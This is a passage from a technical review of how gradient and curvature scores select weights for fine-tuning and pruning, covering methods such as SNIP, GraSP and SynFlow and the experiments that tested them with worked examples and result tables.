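The first-order argument holds only while steps are small enough for curvature not to matter. With the curvature term included and h positive, the best step for a single weight is d = −g/h, which lowers the loss by

g²/(2h)

This is the benefit of updating one weight when the others stay fixed and the loss is quadratic. It has a simple relation to the cost of removal. Let w* = w − g/h be the weight's best value. Then

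cost of removal = ½h·w*² − g²/(2h)

Removing a weight harms the model when the weight's best value is far from zero, whereas training it is worthwhile when its current value is far from that best value.

Weights A and B from the previous section illustrate both. B is already close to its best value of 0.98, so training it can lower the loss by only 0.0004, although removing it raises the loss by 1.45. Training A can lower the loss by 2. Gradient magnitude therefore ranks these two weights correctly for training, though it ranked them wrongly for pruning. It fails on a third weight, C, which has g = 3 and h = 900.

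| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Curvature | 1 | 3 | 900 |
| Best possible fall in loss | 2 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| Change in loss after one step, η = 0.001 | −0.0040 | −0.0000025 | −0.00495 |
| Change in loss after one step, η = 0.01 | −0.0398 | −0.000025 | +0.315 |

C has the largest gradient, but its loss curve is so narrow that even the best step barely reduces the loss. That step is −0.0033, but at a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent moves C by −0.03. Each further step overshoots again and multiplies the distance from the best value by eight. Gradient descent on a single weight is stable only if the learning rate η is below 2/h, which is 2 for A and about 0.0022 for C.

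Optimization theory has studied this trade-off in coordinate descent, which changes one parameter per step. The Gauss-Southwell rule always picks the parameter with the largest gradient magnitude. In *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) build on the fact that if the curvature along every parameter is at most K, moving a parameter with gradient magnitude g by g/K against its gradient lowers the loss by at least g²/(2K). For strongly convex losses, which have a single minimum and curve upwards everywhere, they prove a convergence rate for the rule that ranges from the same as random selection's to n times faster, where n is the number of parameters.

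The two rates are equal when the parameters do not interact and all have the same curvature. The Gauss-Southwell rule has the greatest advantage when one parameter has much lower curvature than the rest. With steps of g/K, the high-curvature parameters reach their best values in one update, but the low-curvature parameter needs many. The Gauss-Southwell rule can update that parameter repeatedly, while random selection updates it on average only once every n steps. When the curvatures are known, Nutini and colleagues get a faster rate by picking the parameter with the largest g²/h, which would rank A above C. All these guarantees depend on choosing again at every step, so they do not apply to a mask that stays fixed throughout fine-tuning.

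### A second-order selection rule

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied this reasoning to language models in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They look for the mask of a given size that allows the lowest loss after fine-tuning, which they describe as an NP-hard problem, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. To make it solvable, they assume that fine-tuned weights stay close to their pretrained values, so a second-order expansion is accurate; that the Hessian is diagonal, so weights do not interact; and that no curvature is negative, because the pretrained weights are already near a minimum for the new task. The best mask then consists of the weights with the largest g²/h, where g is a weight's gradient and h is its diagonal Hessian entry.

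The last assumption is in tension with the purpose of the rule, because the gradients meant to distinguish the weights shrink as the pretrained weights get closer to a minimum for the new task.

In practice, Fu and colleagues replace every h with the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the highest curvature in any direction. They consider the diagonal of the Hessian as hard to compute as the whole matrix, although Optimal Brain Damage had approximated it with about as much computation as a gradient takes. Dividing every g² by the same number leaves the order unchanged, so their working rule is to train the weights with the largest gradient magnitudes. In the example, replacing all three curvatures with 900 puts C above A again. Good results with this rule are therefore evidence for gradient magnitude, but they don't show whether correcting for curvature helps.

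The replacement has a justification if all weights share one small learning rate. At η = 1/900, a single step on C lowers the loss by 0.005 and a single step on A lowers it by 0.0044, so C is the better choice for that step. But C has then reached its best value, while training A could keep lowering the loss for thousands of steps.

Xu and Bu (2025), in *Adaptive parameter-efficient fine-tuning via Hessian-informed subset selection*, measure the curvature instead of assuming it, but for whole groups of parameters, such as all the bias terms. They move one group along the optimizer's proposed step, record the loss at four step sizes, and fit a parabola. Its slope and curvature give the largest possible drop in loss for that group. They add up these drops over training and divide by the number of parameters in the group. By this measure, some groups were about ten thousand times as influential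 per parameter as the bulk of the model. The method is practical for half a dozen groups, but ranking single weights would take several runs of the model per weight.

The squared-gradient score is usually defended as an approximation of h. If it does approximate h, it belongs in the denominator of g²/(2h), so of two weights with the same mean gradient, the one with the lower score is the better one to train. Fine-tuning masks built on this score instead select the weights with the higher scores.

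### What a gradient taken before training misses

A fixed mask relies on gradients from the start of training, and these can change as soon as other weights move. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, is an extreme example. It freezes the model's weight matrices and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, B·A, to each one. B starts at zero, so A initially has no effect and its gradient is exactly zero at the first step. A mask chosen from gradients at that step would freeze every entry of A, including those that become useful once B has moved.

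In pretrained models, the set of weights with the largest gradients seems to change moderately from batch to batch. Song and colleagues compared the 1% of weights with the largest gradients in the first batch with the top 1% in each later batch. The first set captured a somewhat smaller share of the later gradients than each batch's own top 1%, and the shortfall was large only in outlying batches. The shortfall was greater in a model trained from scratch.

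The obvious remedy is to choose the mask again during training. Mrabah and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using sign steps on about 0.1% of the weights. With one training image per class, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 72.7% when they renewed the mask at every step and 71.5% when they kept the first mask. Renewal also lets more weights change over the run, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better weights. Renewal can also disrupt training. When Fu and colleagues ran an earlier method that revised its mask every 600 steps, the training error jumped almost back to its initial value after each revision.

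The initial gradient is also only an estimate. In the CLIP experiments, the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients on one image per class shared 33% of their members with the 0.1% with the largest gradients on the full training set. Chance would give an overlap of 0.1%, so the ranking is informative, but two thirds of the chosen weights were different. This may matter less than the overlap suggests, because swapping weights with nearly equal gradients makes little difference. The harm is greater when some weights have much noisier gradients than others, since a large gradient on a few examples may then be mostly noise.

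Joint effects are harder to deal with. Consider the loss

L = (a + b − 2)² + (c − 1)²

with all three weights at zero and room to train two of them. The gradients of a and b are −4 and that of c is −2, so gradient magnitude selects a and b. Either of these can remove the first term alone, and training both gains nothing more, for a total fall of 4. Training a and c lowers the loss by 5. Using g²/(2h) does not help, because it gives a and b a score of 4 each and c a score of 1. An exact second-order score for a set of weights would be ½·gᵀ·H⁻¹·g, with g and H restricted to that set, and finding the best set would mean comparing an enormous number of them.

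Xu and Bu add up the estimated reductions in loss from each group of parameters as if they were independent, so their method never predicts that training another group will make the result worse. In GPT2-large, however, perplexity was 3.26 when they trained only the normalization parameters and 3.32 when they also trained one of the two LoRA matrices. The difference is small, and interactions between groups are only one possible cause.

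Finally, all of these formulas concern the training loss, while fine-tuning aims at good results on new data. Fu and colleagues derived a bound on how much a fine-tuned model's loss on one example depends on having trained on that example:

2ρ² / ((Λ + 2(1 − p))·n)

Here p is the fraction of weights that train, n is the number of examples, ρ limits how fast the loss can change, and Λ is the smallest curvature. Training fewer weights tightens the bound, but the choice of weights affects it only through how well the model fits the training data. A random mask and a gradient mask of the same size therefore get the same guarantee if they fit that data equally well.

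Following the training gradient more closely may even reduce accuracy in longer training. When Mrabah and colleagues extended training on one image per class to 300 epochs (passes over the training data), accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 1.85 points with the renewed mask and 0.93 points with the fixed one.

### Why the mask and the learning rate go together

Mrabah and colleagues derive the score that a mask should maximize for a sign step of size λ. It is the size of the true gradient, times the reliability of its estimated sign, minus ½λ·h. Reliability is 1 for a sign that is always right and 0 for one that is right half the time. With perfectly reliable signs, A scores 2 − 0.5λ and C scores 3 − 450λ. The ranking of these two weights therefore depends on the learning rate, with C scoring higher for steps below about 0.0022 and A for larger ones. Above about 0.0067, C's score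 is negative and C should not be trained.

The dependence also runs the other way, since the mask determines which learning rates work. Suppose that 1,000 weights at zero feed a single output that should equal 1, and that the loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ − 1)²

Every weight starts with a gradient of −1. When all 1,000 weights train, a learning rate of 0.001 solves the problem in one step, and any rate above 0.002 makes training diverge. When only ten weights train, a rate of 0.1 solves it in one step. At 0.001, those ten weights would need about 69 steps to halve the error, and an experimenter might conclude that they were a poor choice. Each of the ten also has to move by 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the total distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) is ten times as long.

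Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, analyze linear regression with far more weights than examples. They prove that if a random mask leaves a fraction p of the weights trainable, the curvatures of the loss shrink to roughly p times their original values. Gradient descent is stable only when the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the highest usable learning rate grows roughly as 1/p. Their lower bound on the distance to the solution also grows as p shrinks, so small learning rates leave a model with a sparse mask undertrained. They also observed flatter losses and more distant solutions in language models, where the best learning rates were as high as 0.1 for the sparsest masks.

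For sign steps, Mrabah and colleagues derive a gentler rule, in which the best step size is proportional to 1/√k when k weights are trained. Training 0.1% of the weights instead of all of them would raise it about 32-fold. The rule assumes that average curvature per weight stays about the same as fewer weights are trained, and they present it as a guide to scaling, not a prediction of the best learning rate.

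A gradient mask probably needs a smaller increase in learning rate than a random one. If the loss is quadratic and never negative, changing a single weight with gradient g and curvature h can lower it by as much as g²/(2h). This can't exceed the current loss L, so h is at least g²/(2L). Weights with very large gradients must therefore also have high curvature. A mask of such weights tends to retain more of the network's curvature than a random mask of the same size, and to become unstable at a lower learning rate. The random mask may hardly train at the low rates usual for full fine-tuning, and the gradient mask may diverge at the rate that suits the random mask. A comparison at one shared rate can favour either mask, depending on the rate, so a fair test requires tuning the rate separately for each.

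## Experiments that measure the real loss change after removal

To test a pruning score, researchers set a weight or filter to zero, run the data through the network again and compare the change in loss with the score's prediction. Most of the main experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used image classifiers that are small by current standards. These experiments largely settled how well first-order scores estimate the change in loss in those networks. They also showed that a better estimate often makes little difference after retraining.

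### Scoring whole filters

In 2019 Molchanov and colleagues set one filter at a time to zero, measured the loss on a few thousand ImageNet images and squared the difference from the original loss. They ranked the filters in three pretrained networks by these squared differences, then checked how well several scores reproduced the rankings. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The first number compares filters across the whole network, and the number in brackets is the average of the correlations within each layer.

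| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-gradient product summed over the filter, then squared | 0.965 (0.870) | 0.999 (0.974) | 0.932 (0.849) |
| Weight-gradient product squared for each weight, then summed | 0.874 (0.740) | 0.983 (0.627) | 0.817 (0.836) |
| Weight magnitude | 0.587 (0.651) | 0.812 (0.603) | 0.300 (0.737) |

The score in the first row ranks filters in almost the same order as direct measurement. Weight magnitude does much worse, though in DenseNet-201 most of its disadvantage comes from comparing filters in different layers. Computing the reference values on test images instead of training images did not change the order of the methods.

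Whole filters may be easier to score than single weights. Molchanov and colleagues put a gate on each filter's output and used the derivative of the loss with respect to that gate, which equals the sum of w·g over the filter's weights. Products with opposite signs cancel in this sum, just as their first-order effects on the loss cancel when the whole filter is removed. Squaring each product before summing discards the signs, which probably explains the lower correlations in the second row. Summing may also average out some of the noise in individual gradients.

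Filters are also easier to test than single weights. ResNet-101 has about 20,000 prunable filters but 45 million parameters, so it is feasible to measure the effect of removing every filter but not every weight. The high correlations in the table therefore do not show that the score works equally well for single weights.

Even for filters, the position of the switch matters. Many image networks use batch normalization, a step that rescales each filter's output to a standard mean and spread. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, moving the switch from after this step to before it lowered the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275 in the first layer of each block, probably because normalization cancels any change of scale. Turning a switch placed before normalization from 1 to 0.9 has no effect on the loss, so the derivative is zero, but turning it to 0 erases the signal.

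*Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) applied the same test to individual weights by zeroing them one at a time. Removing some of them lowered the loss, but removing many such weights together could eliminate the expected improvement, especially later in training. Absolute scores, which do not favor these weights, worked better for pruning many at once. Molchanov and colleagues found a similar problem with signed scores in Optimal Brain Damage. The method's squared scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the measured values in ResNet-18, but pruning with its signed scores worked poorly because some of the estimated curvatures were negative.

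### One round or many

Laurent and colleagues studied single weights at much higher sparsity. They trained a fully connected network with 260,000 parameters on MNIST, and a VGG11 with 9.7 million parameters and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, each from five random seeds. They then removed 98.85% of the weights on MNIST and 95.6% on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of pruning rounds from 1 to 140, with no retraining between rounds. In each round they recomputed the scores on 1,000 training examples, and using the whole training set made no difference.

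They compared magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage, the linear score |w·g|, and the quadratic score, which includes both slope and curvature. They also varied λ, the strength of the step-size penalty ½λ·w², which discourages removing large weights. The table shows the change in training loss after 140 rounds at the best λ for each score, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Network | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Linear | Quadratic |
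|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.02 ± 0.10 | 1.83 ± 0.11 | 1.17 ± 0.03 | 1.05 ± 0.04 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 1.84 ± 0.44 | 0.89 ± 0.24 | 0.90 ± 0.21 | 0.86 ± 0.22 |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 2.23 ± 0.14 | 1.95 ± 0.46 | 1.36 ± 0.18 | 1.22 ± 0.31 |

Using more rounds greatly reduced the damage from pruning with the linear and quadratic scores. The penalty also helped, mainly on CIFAR-10. Laurent and colleagues suspect it helped more there because each round still removes many weights. With 140 rounds, pruning VGG11 removes about 66,000 weights per round, compared with about 1,800 for the MNIST network.

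A schedule that removes many weights in the early rounds and progressively fewer later keeps the size of each combined step more even than one that removes the same number every round. The equal-number schedule took roughly ten times as many rounds to reach the same loss.

The earlier example of two interchangeable weights, with L = (a + b − 2)² and both weights at 1, suggests why more rounds help a first-order score so much. At the start, both gradients and both linear scores are zero. After a is removed, the gradient of b is −2 and its linear score is 2. Removing b would now raise the loss by 3, which is exactly its quadratic score. The Optimal Brain Damage score leaves out the gradient term and is still 1. Recomputed gradients thus contain information about interactions with weights already removed, which may be why the linear score beat Optimal Brain Damage on two of the three networks.

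The linear score came close to the quadratic one everywhere. On CIFAR-10 the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds, and the quadratic score had a clear advantage only on MNIST. Laurent and colleagues suggest using the linear score instead because it needs no curvature. However, they used only the diagonal of an approximate Hessian, so the result does not show that it is useless to model interactions directly, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. Because the best λ could be above zero, some of the linear results may also come from a mixture of |w·g| and magnitude.

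Molchanov and colleagues also found that repeated scoring helps. They removed 10,000 filters from ResNet-101, either 100 at a time with training in between or all at once. The final error on ImageNet was 24.6% with gradual removal and 25.3% with a single step, compared with 22.6% for the unpruned network. In ResNet-18, even rankings from direct measurement did much worse when computed only once at the start.

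But more rounds do not always reduce the damage. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) removed blocks of features from one layer of a network that predicts the energy of groups of atoms, then measured the change in predicted energy. The figures below are average absolute changes in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

| Share removed | Estimate, one round | Actual, one round | Estimate, many rounds | Actual, many rounds |
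|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| 75% | 37.5 | 46.6 | 45.7 | 46.6 |

At 75%, recomputing the scores almost eliminated the error in the estimate, but the blocks chosen were no less harmful to remove. This differs from Laurent and colleagues' results, perhaps because blocks are coarser than single weights or because sparsity was lower here.

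Pruning is still greedy when scores are recomputed, because each round removes the parts that look least harmful at that moment. To measure how much this loses, Molchanov and colleagues tried every combination of filters in the first layer of a small network. For small numbers of filters, the best combination was not significantly better than the one found by removing the least harmful filter, measuring again and repeating.

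Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, found a larger gap between exhaustive search and first-order scores. They tried every way of keeping three, six or nine of the 12 attention heads (units that work in parallel) in the last layer of a vision transformer. The best subsets changed the model's predicted probabilities by 62% to 81% less than the subsets chosen using the scores, as measured by a standard divergence. Exhaustive search always does at least as well on the measure it minimizes, but the size of the gap suggests that interactions among heads matter. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

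### Low loss after pruning and accuracy after retraining

Comparing a score with the measured change in loss tests the score's accuracy, but not whether the loss immediately after pruning is the right target, since engineers often retrain a pruned network before using it. Laurent and colleagues therefore retrained all their pruned networks with the original training settings. The table gives the increase in validation error over the unpruned network, in percentage points, before and after retraining. Each figure is the best over all settings at that stage, so the before and after figures may come from different runs.

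| Network | Magnitude, before | Linear, before | Magnitude, after | Linear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 72.1 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 74.1 | 26.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An advantage of about 50 points shrank to half a point or less. On CIFAR-10, the quadratic score's lead over magnitude in training loss disappeared after one epoch of retraining. Across individual runs, the rank correlation between the change in loss after pruning and the final error was 0.67 on MNIST but only 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. Trying nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay did not strengthen the correlation, so poor retraining settings were not the cause of its weakness.

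The choice of weights still mattered, since networks pruned at random on CIFAR-10 could not recover and stayed at 90% error, which is chance level for ten classes. VGG11 regained its original accuracy after retraining at 89.3% sparsity, but at 98.6% it performed at chance level whichever score was used, so useful differences between scores can appear only between those two sparsity levels.

Molchanov and colleagues ran perhaps the most direct test of whether a better estimate of the loss change would improve pruning, by pruning with the measured changes themselves. They removed all but about 35% of the prunable filters in a small residual network and retrained it. Accuracy with direct measurement was 89.7%, no better than the 89.8% with the first-order score, which only estimates the change. Random selection gave 71.5% and magnitude gave 62.0%.

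In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained about 37,000 models to test whether a lower loss after pruning leads to higher final accuracy. If it always did, Kendall's rank correlation between the two would be −1. In a tiny digit classifier, where they could try every mask, removing half the filters in one layer gave correlations between −0.51 and −0.60. Removing half the filters in all three layers weakened the correlation to −0.14. In larger networks, they sampled masks at random and found correlations of 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18. In VGG19, 71% of the sampled masks gave better final accuracy than the mask with the lowest loss.

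They conclude that choosing weights by their effect on the loss is not valid for modern networks that undergo retraining. Their evidence is weaker for masks that preserve the loss well, because it comes from random masks, which rarely do. For example, all ten masks for their vision transformer gave a training loss between 6.98 and 7.07, worse than the 6.91 from guessing evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Small differences among networks this badly damaged are weak evidence about a mask that leaves the network working.

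Feng and colleagues also tested the first-order score on a ResNet-50. Neither the scores nor the magnitudes of the removed filters correlated detectably with final accuracy. Accuracy after 10% of the usual retraining was a much better predictor, but measuring it requires some training for every candidate mask. They accept that loss-based scores remain useful when no retraining follows.

Similar signs appear in language models. In *Small LLMs* (2026), a pruned model's perplexity exceeded 24,000, but after retraining it performed about as well as models pruned by other methods. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) found no detectable benefit from retraining with the same loss function used to compute the first-order scores.

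### Pruning early in training

When pruning happens early in training, the current loss is an even less obvious target, because most of the learning is still to come. Lubana and Dick offer a reason why magnitude might be a better guide at this stage. With very small gradient steps, each weight contributes to the fall in loss at a rate equal to its squared gradient, so a weight that has moved a distance d in time T has contributed at least d²/T. Weights usually start near zero, so large weights are mostly those that have moved far. For filters, the correlation between magnitude and distance from the starting point was 0.994.

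Lubana and Dick infer that a network that keeps its large weights will learn faster after pruning. This does not strictly follow, since a weight's past contribution may not predict its future one, but their results are mostly consistent with it. They pruned filters from three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used 1, 5 or 25 rounds of pruning, with an epoch of training before each round. Pruning by magnitude gave higher final accuracy than pruning by the first-order loss score in at least 16 of the 18 comparisons, by up to 1.4 percentage points. Networks pruned by magnitude also improved faster early on.

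The product of the two scores, |w|·|w·g|, combined some advantages of both. With 25 rounds, it beat magnitude in five of six comparisons, though by less than a point each time. The gains over random selection were less consistent. On CIFAR-100 with a single round, VGG-13 lost 5.7 points of accuracy with random pruning and 1.0 with the loss score, but ResNet-56 lost about 4 points with either method.

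Lubana and Dick also examined GraSP, which removes weights to increase the overall size of the remaining gradients, on the theory that larger gradients mean faster learning. They found that its scores closely track the signed first-order change in loss, so it tends to prune the filters whose removal does the most harm. The original GraSP limits this problem by softening the network's outputs when computing the scores. Without this softening, 25 rounds of pruning reduced ResNet-56 to chance accuracy on both datasets. Taking the absolute value of the same score, which favours removals that leave the gradients about the same size, kept accuracy at 91.6% on CIFAR-10. These results show that large gradients after pruning can be a sign of damage.

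## Experiments that scramble the chosen mask

The earliest a network can be pruned is before training, when its weights are still random. Pruning a trained network saves computation only when the network is in use, whereas pruning at the start could also save it during training. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis (2019) gave some reason to expect that this might work. It holds that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network when trained alone. The original way to find one is to train the whole network, delete the smallest weights and reset the others to their starting values. Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, point out that this method still requires training the full network.

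Several gradient-based methods try to find a good subnetwork before training the network. A simple experiment tests whether they choose the right weights. The experimenter shuffles the method's mask within each layer, so that every layer keeps the same number of weights but in random positions, and then trains the network. If accuracy is the same as with the original mask, the choice of individual weights within each layer didn't affect it.

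### SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow

SNIP begins with random weights whose spread depends on the size of each layer, which keeps signals at roughly the same strength throughout the network. It computes gradients on one mini-batch, scores each weight by |w·g|, keeps the highest-scoring weights from the whole network and permanently sets the rest to zero. The network is then trained normally. Lee and colleagues argued that connections that strongly affect the loss, in either direction, should stay so that training can adjust them. They described the remaining connections as relevant to the task.

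Wang and colleagues saw little point in preserving the loss of an untrained network, and designed GraSP to preserve the speed of learning instead, as measured by the sum of all squared gradients, gᵀg. Deleting one weight changes the gradients of the others. To first order, deleting weight i changes the sum by

−2·w_i·(Hg)_i

where (Hg)_i is the sum of H_ij·g_j over all weights j. One further backward pass gives this quantity for every weight without building the Hessian. GraSP deletes the weights with the highest values of −w_i·(Hg)_i, because their removal should increase gᵀg the most or reduce it the least. For example, a weight of 0.5 with (Hg)_i = −2 has a score of 1 and is likely to go, while the same weight with (Hg)_i = 2 has a score of −1 and is likely to stay. The score contains second derivatives, but it is still a first-order estimate of the change in gᵀg, and it treats each deletion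 separately.

SynFlow scores weights without using any data. In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) replace every weight with its absolute value, feed in an input of all ones and add up the outputs to get a number R. Each weight's score is its absolute value times the derivative of R with respect to that absolute value. In a plain ReLU network without biases, each path from input to output contributes the product of its absolute weights to R, so a weight's score is the total contribution of the paths that pass through it.

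A network with one input, two hidden units and one output has two paths. If the weights are 2 and 0.5 on one path and 1 and 0.1 on the other, R is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Both weights on the first path score 1, and both on the second score 0.1. SynFlow therefore ranks the weight of 0.5 above the weight of 1, while ranking by magnitude would reverse them. SynFlow deletes the lowest-scoring weights, recomputes the scores and repeats this 100 times. To keep 1% of the weights, it removes about 4.5% of the remaining weights in each round.

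### Why a gradient score can empty a layer

SynFlow was a response to layer collapse, in which a method deletes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights it could remove. Signals can then no longer pass through the network, so training fails. Wang and colleagues had noticed that SNIP tended to remove nearly all the weights of one layer at high sparsities such as 99%. Tanaka and colleagues traced the problem to a conservation law for w·g, which is easiest to see in a single ReLU neuron.

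Suppose that the neuron receives signals x_k through weights w_k. Its total input is z = Σ w_k·x_k, and it sends its output a to the units of the next layer through weights v_i. Let e_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the total input of unit i. The gradient of v_i is then e_i·a, and summing weight times gradient over the outgoing weights gives

Σ v_i·e_i·a = a·Σ e_i·v_i = a·∂L/∂a

The gradient of w_k is x_k·∂L/∂z, so the same sum over the incoming weights is

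Σ w_k·x_k·∂L/∂z = z·∂L/∂z

When z is positive, a equals z and the two derivatives are equal, so the sums are equal. When z is negative, a and ∂L/∂z are both zero, so both sums are zero. With a bias counted as an incoming weight on a constant signal of 1, the incoming and outgoing sums therefore match on every example and on average. This is why both products were 0.1 in the earlier example of rescaling a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight.

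The outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, w·g therefore adds up to the same total in every layer. The average score in a layer is this total divided by the number of weights, so the average in a layer with 100,000 weights is one hundredth of the average in a layer with 1,000. A single cutoff for the whole network prunes the largest layer most heavily and, if high enough, removes it completely.

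SNIP's scores do not obey the law exactly because SNIP takes absolute values, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel. The law also fails with batch normalization. Scaling all of a neuron's incoming weights does not change its normalized output, so w·g sums to zero over those weights. Even so, Tanaka and colleagues measured SNIP and GraSP scores in a VGG-19 network, with and without batch normalization, and found that a layer's average score was roughly inversely proportional to its size.

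Recomputing the scores counteracts the problem because, as a large layer loses weights, its fixed total is spread over fewer of them and their average score rises. Tanaka and colleagues proved that no layer empties while emptying one is avoidable, if scores are positive and obey the law and if each round, whenever possible, removes less total score than one layer contains. The proof relies on the fact that emptying a layer would mean removing its entire total in a single round. In their experiments on 12 combinations of network and dataset, SynFlow gave the best accuracy once fewer than about 3% of the weights remained. Recomputing SNIP's scores delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

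The theorem concerns how many weights each layer keeps. It gives no reason to think that the highest-scoring weights within a layer are the right ones to keep.

### Shuffling, redrawing and inverting

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow and plain magnitude pruning on four image networks. They compared these with magnitude pruning after training, in one round followed by a full run of retraining. The table gives the highest sparsity at which each method still matched the unpruned network's accuracy. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

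| Network and data | Magnitude, after training | SNIP, before training | SynFlow, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | no higher than random pruning | no higher than random pruning |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 59% | 59% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 96.5% | 89.3% | 79% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 67.2% | no higher than random pruning | no higher than random pruning |

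Random pruning preserved accuracy up to 20% sparsity on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. On ResNet-50 at 60% sparsity, magnitude pruning after training did not reduce accuracy, but SNIP lowered it from 76.2% to 73.9% and GraSP to 73.4%. All the methods generally beat random pruning, but none was best in every case, and magnitude pruning of the untrained network was often competitive with the more elaborate scores.

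Frankle and colleagues then altered the pruned networks in three ways before training them. Shuffling the mask within each layer never reduced accuracy on these networks and sometimes improved it. Keeping the mask but drawing new random values for the weights did not change accuracy. Inverting the scores, which meant deleting the highest-scoring weights and keeping the lowest, reduced accuracy for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow, but not for GraSP.

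One possible reason shuffling did no harm is that it could have reconnected weights that the mask had kept but cut off from the output, making the network effectively larger. Frankle and colleagues counted the connected weights. At the highest sparsity where the benchmark still matched full accuracy, shuffling increased their number by at most 0.26%, far too little to explain the result.

The result for magnitude pruning is not very surprising, because the initial weights within a layer are independent draws from one distribution, so the positions of the largest ones are already random. The magnitudes differ systematically only between layers, because the usual initialization gives each layer its own variance. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same variance, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow kept their accuracy in that test, so their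 scores contain some information about the layers beyond the initial variances.

Inversion is harder to interpret, since it also changes how many weights each layer keeps. Keeping the weights with the lowest SNIP scores, for example, favours the largest layers and can leave few weights in the small ones. The fall in accuracy therefore does not show that the scores rank weights correctly within a layer. Tanaka and colleagues make a similar point about SynFlow, arguing that deleting its highest-scoring weights encourages layer collapse. They take this as evidence that the scores correctly measure importance between layers. They also deny that shuffling undermines the justification for SynFlow, because they designed the method to avoid layer collapse.

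Inverting GraSP's scores, which keeps the weights that should reduce gᵀg instead of those that should increase it, gave the same accuracy. This result is more damaging. Deleting the weights with the smallest absolute GraSP scores worked better than the original rule on some networks, which agrees with Lubana and Dick's results for pruning filters early in training.

SynFlow performed better with shuffled masks on ResNet-20 and ResNet-18 at high sparsities, because its original masks delete whole channels. When a neuron loses an outgoing weight, its incoming weights lie on fewer paths, so their scores fall and they are more likely to be pruned in the next round. At the highest sparsity where the benchmark matched full accuracy, SynFlow removed 69% of the channels in ResNet-18, while SNIP removed 32%. With shuffling, SynFlow removed 3.5%.

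Frankle and colleagues also tested a small fully connected network on MNIST, where each first-layer weight connects to one particular pixel. Shuffling the masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow reduced accuracy, but only at the highest sparsities, where accuracy was already falling steeply. Inverting GraSP did reduce accuracy on this network.

Apart from those exceptions, judged by accuracy after full training, the scores were useful for setting the proportion of weights to keep in each layer, but gave little or no useful information about which ones to keep. |w·g| might still predict how deleting a weight immediately changes the loss, but before training that loss is at chance level. The proportions were also only approximate. On ResNet-20, SynFlow removed less than 30% of the weights in the early layers and GraSP more than 60%, yet the best and worst pruning methods differed by less than one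 percentage point in accuracy.

### Random tickets

At about the same time, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) reached the same result in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* with a ResNet32 and a VGG19 on CIFAR-10. They also tested whether the data used to compute the masks matter. They computed masks on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images. SNIP, GraSP and the original lottery ticket procedure all did as well as with masks from real data. This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' view that SNIP finds connections relevant to the task, at least if keeping relevant connections is supposed to improve accuracy.

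If only the proportions matter, a simple formula for them might be enough. Su and colleagues let the share of weights kept in layer l of a ResNet with L layers be proportional to

(L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1)

so that later layers keep less. With 32 layers, the first would keep about three and a half times the share of the sixteenth. The final linear layer always keeps 30%, and for VGG networks they divide the formula by l² to make the shares fall faster. Within each layer they choose the weights at random. They call the results random tickets. The table compares their test accuracy, in percent, with that of SNIP and GraSP.

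| Network and data | Share removed | SNIP | GraSP | Random tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93.4 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 81.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 87.9 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
| VGG19, Tiny-ImageNet | 98% | 9.4 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | 98% | 32.1 | 39.4 | 43.9 |

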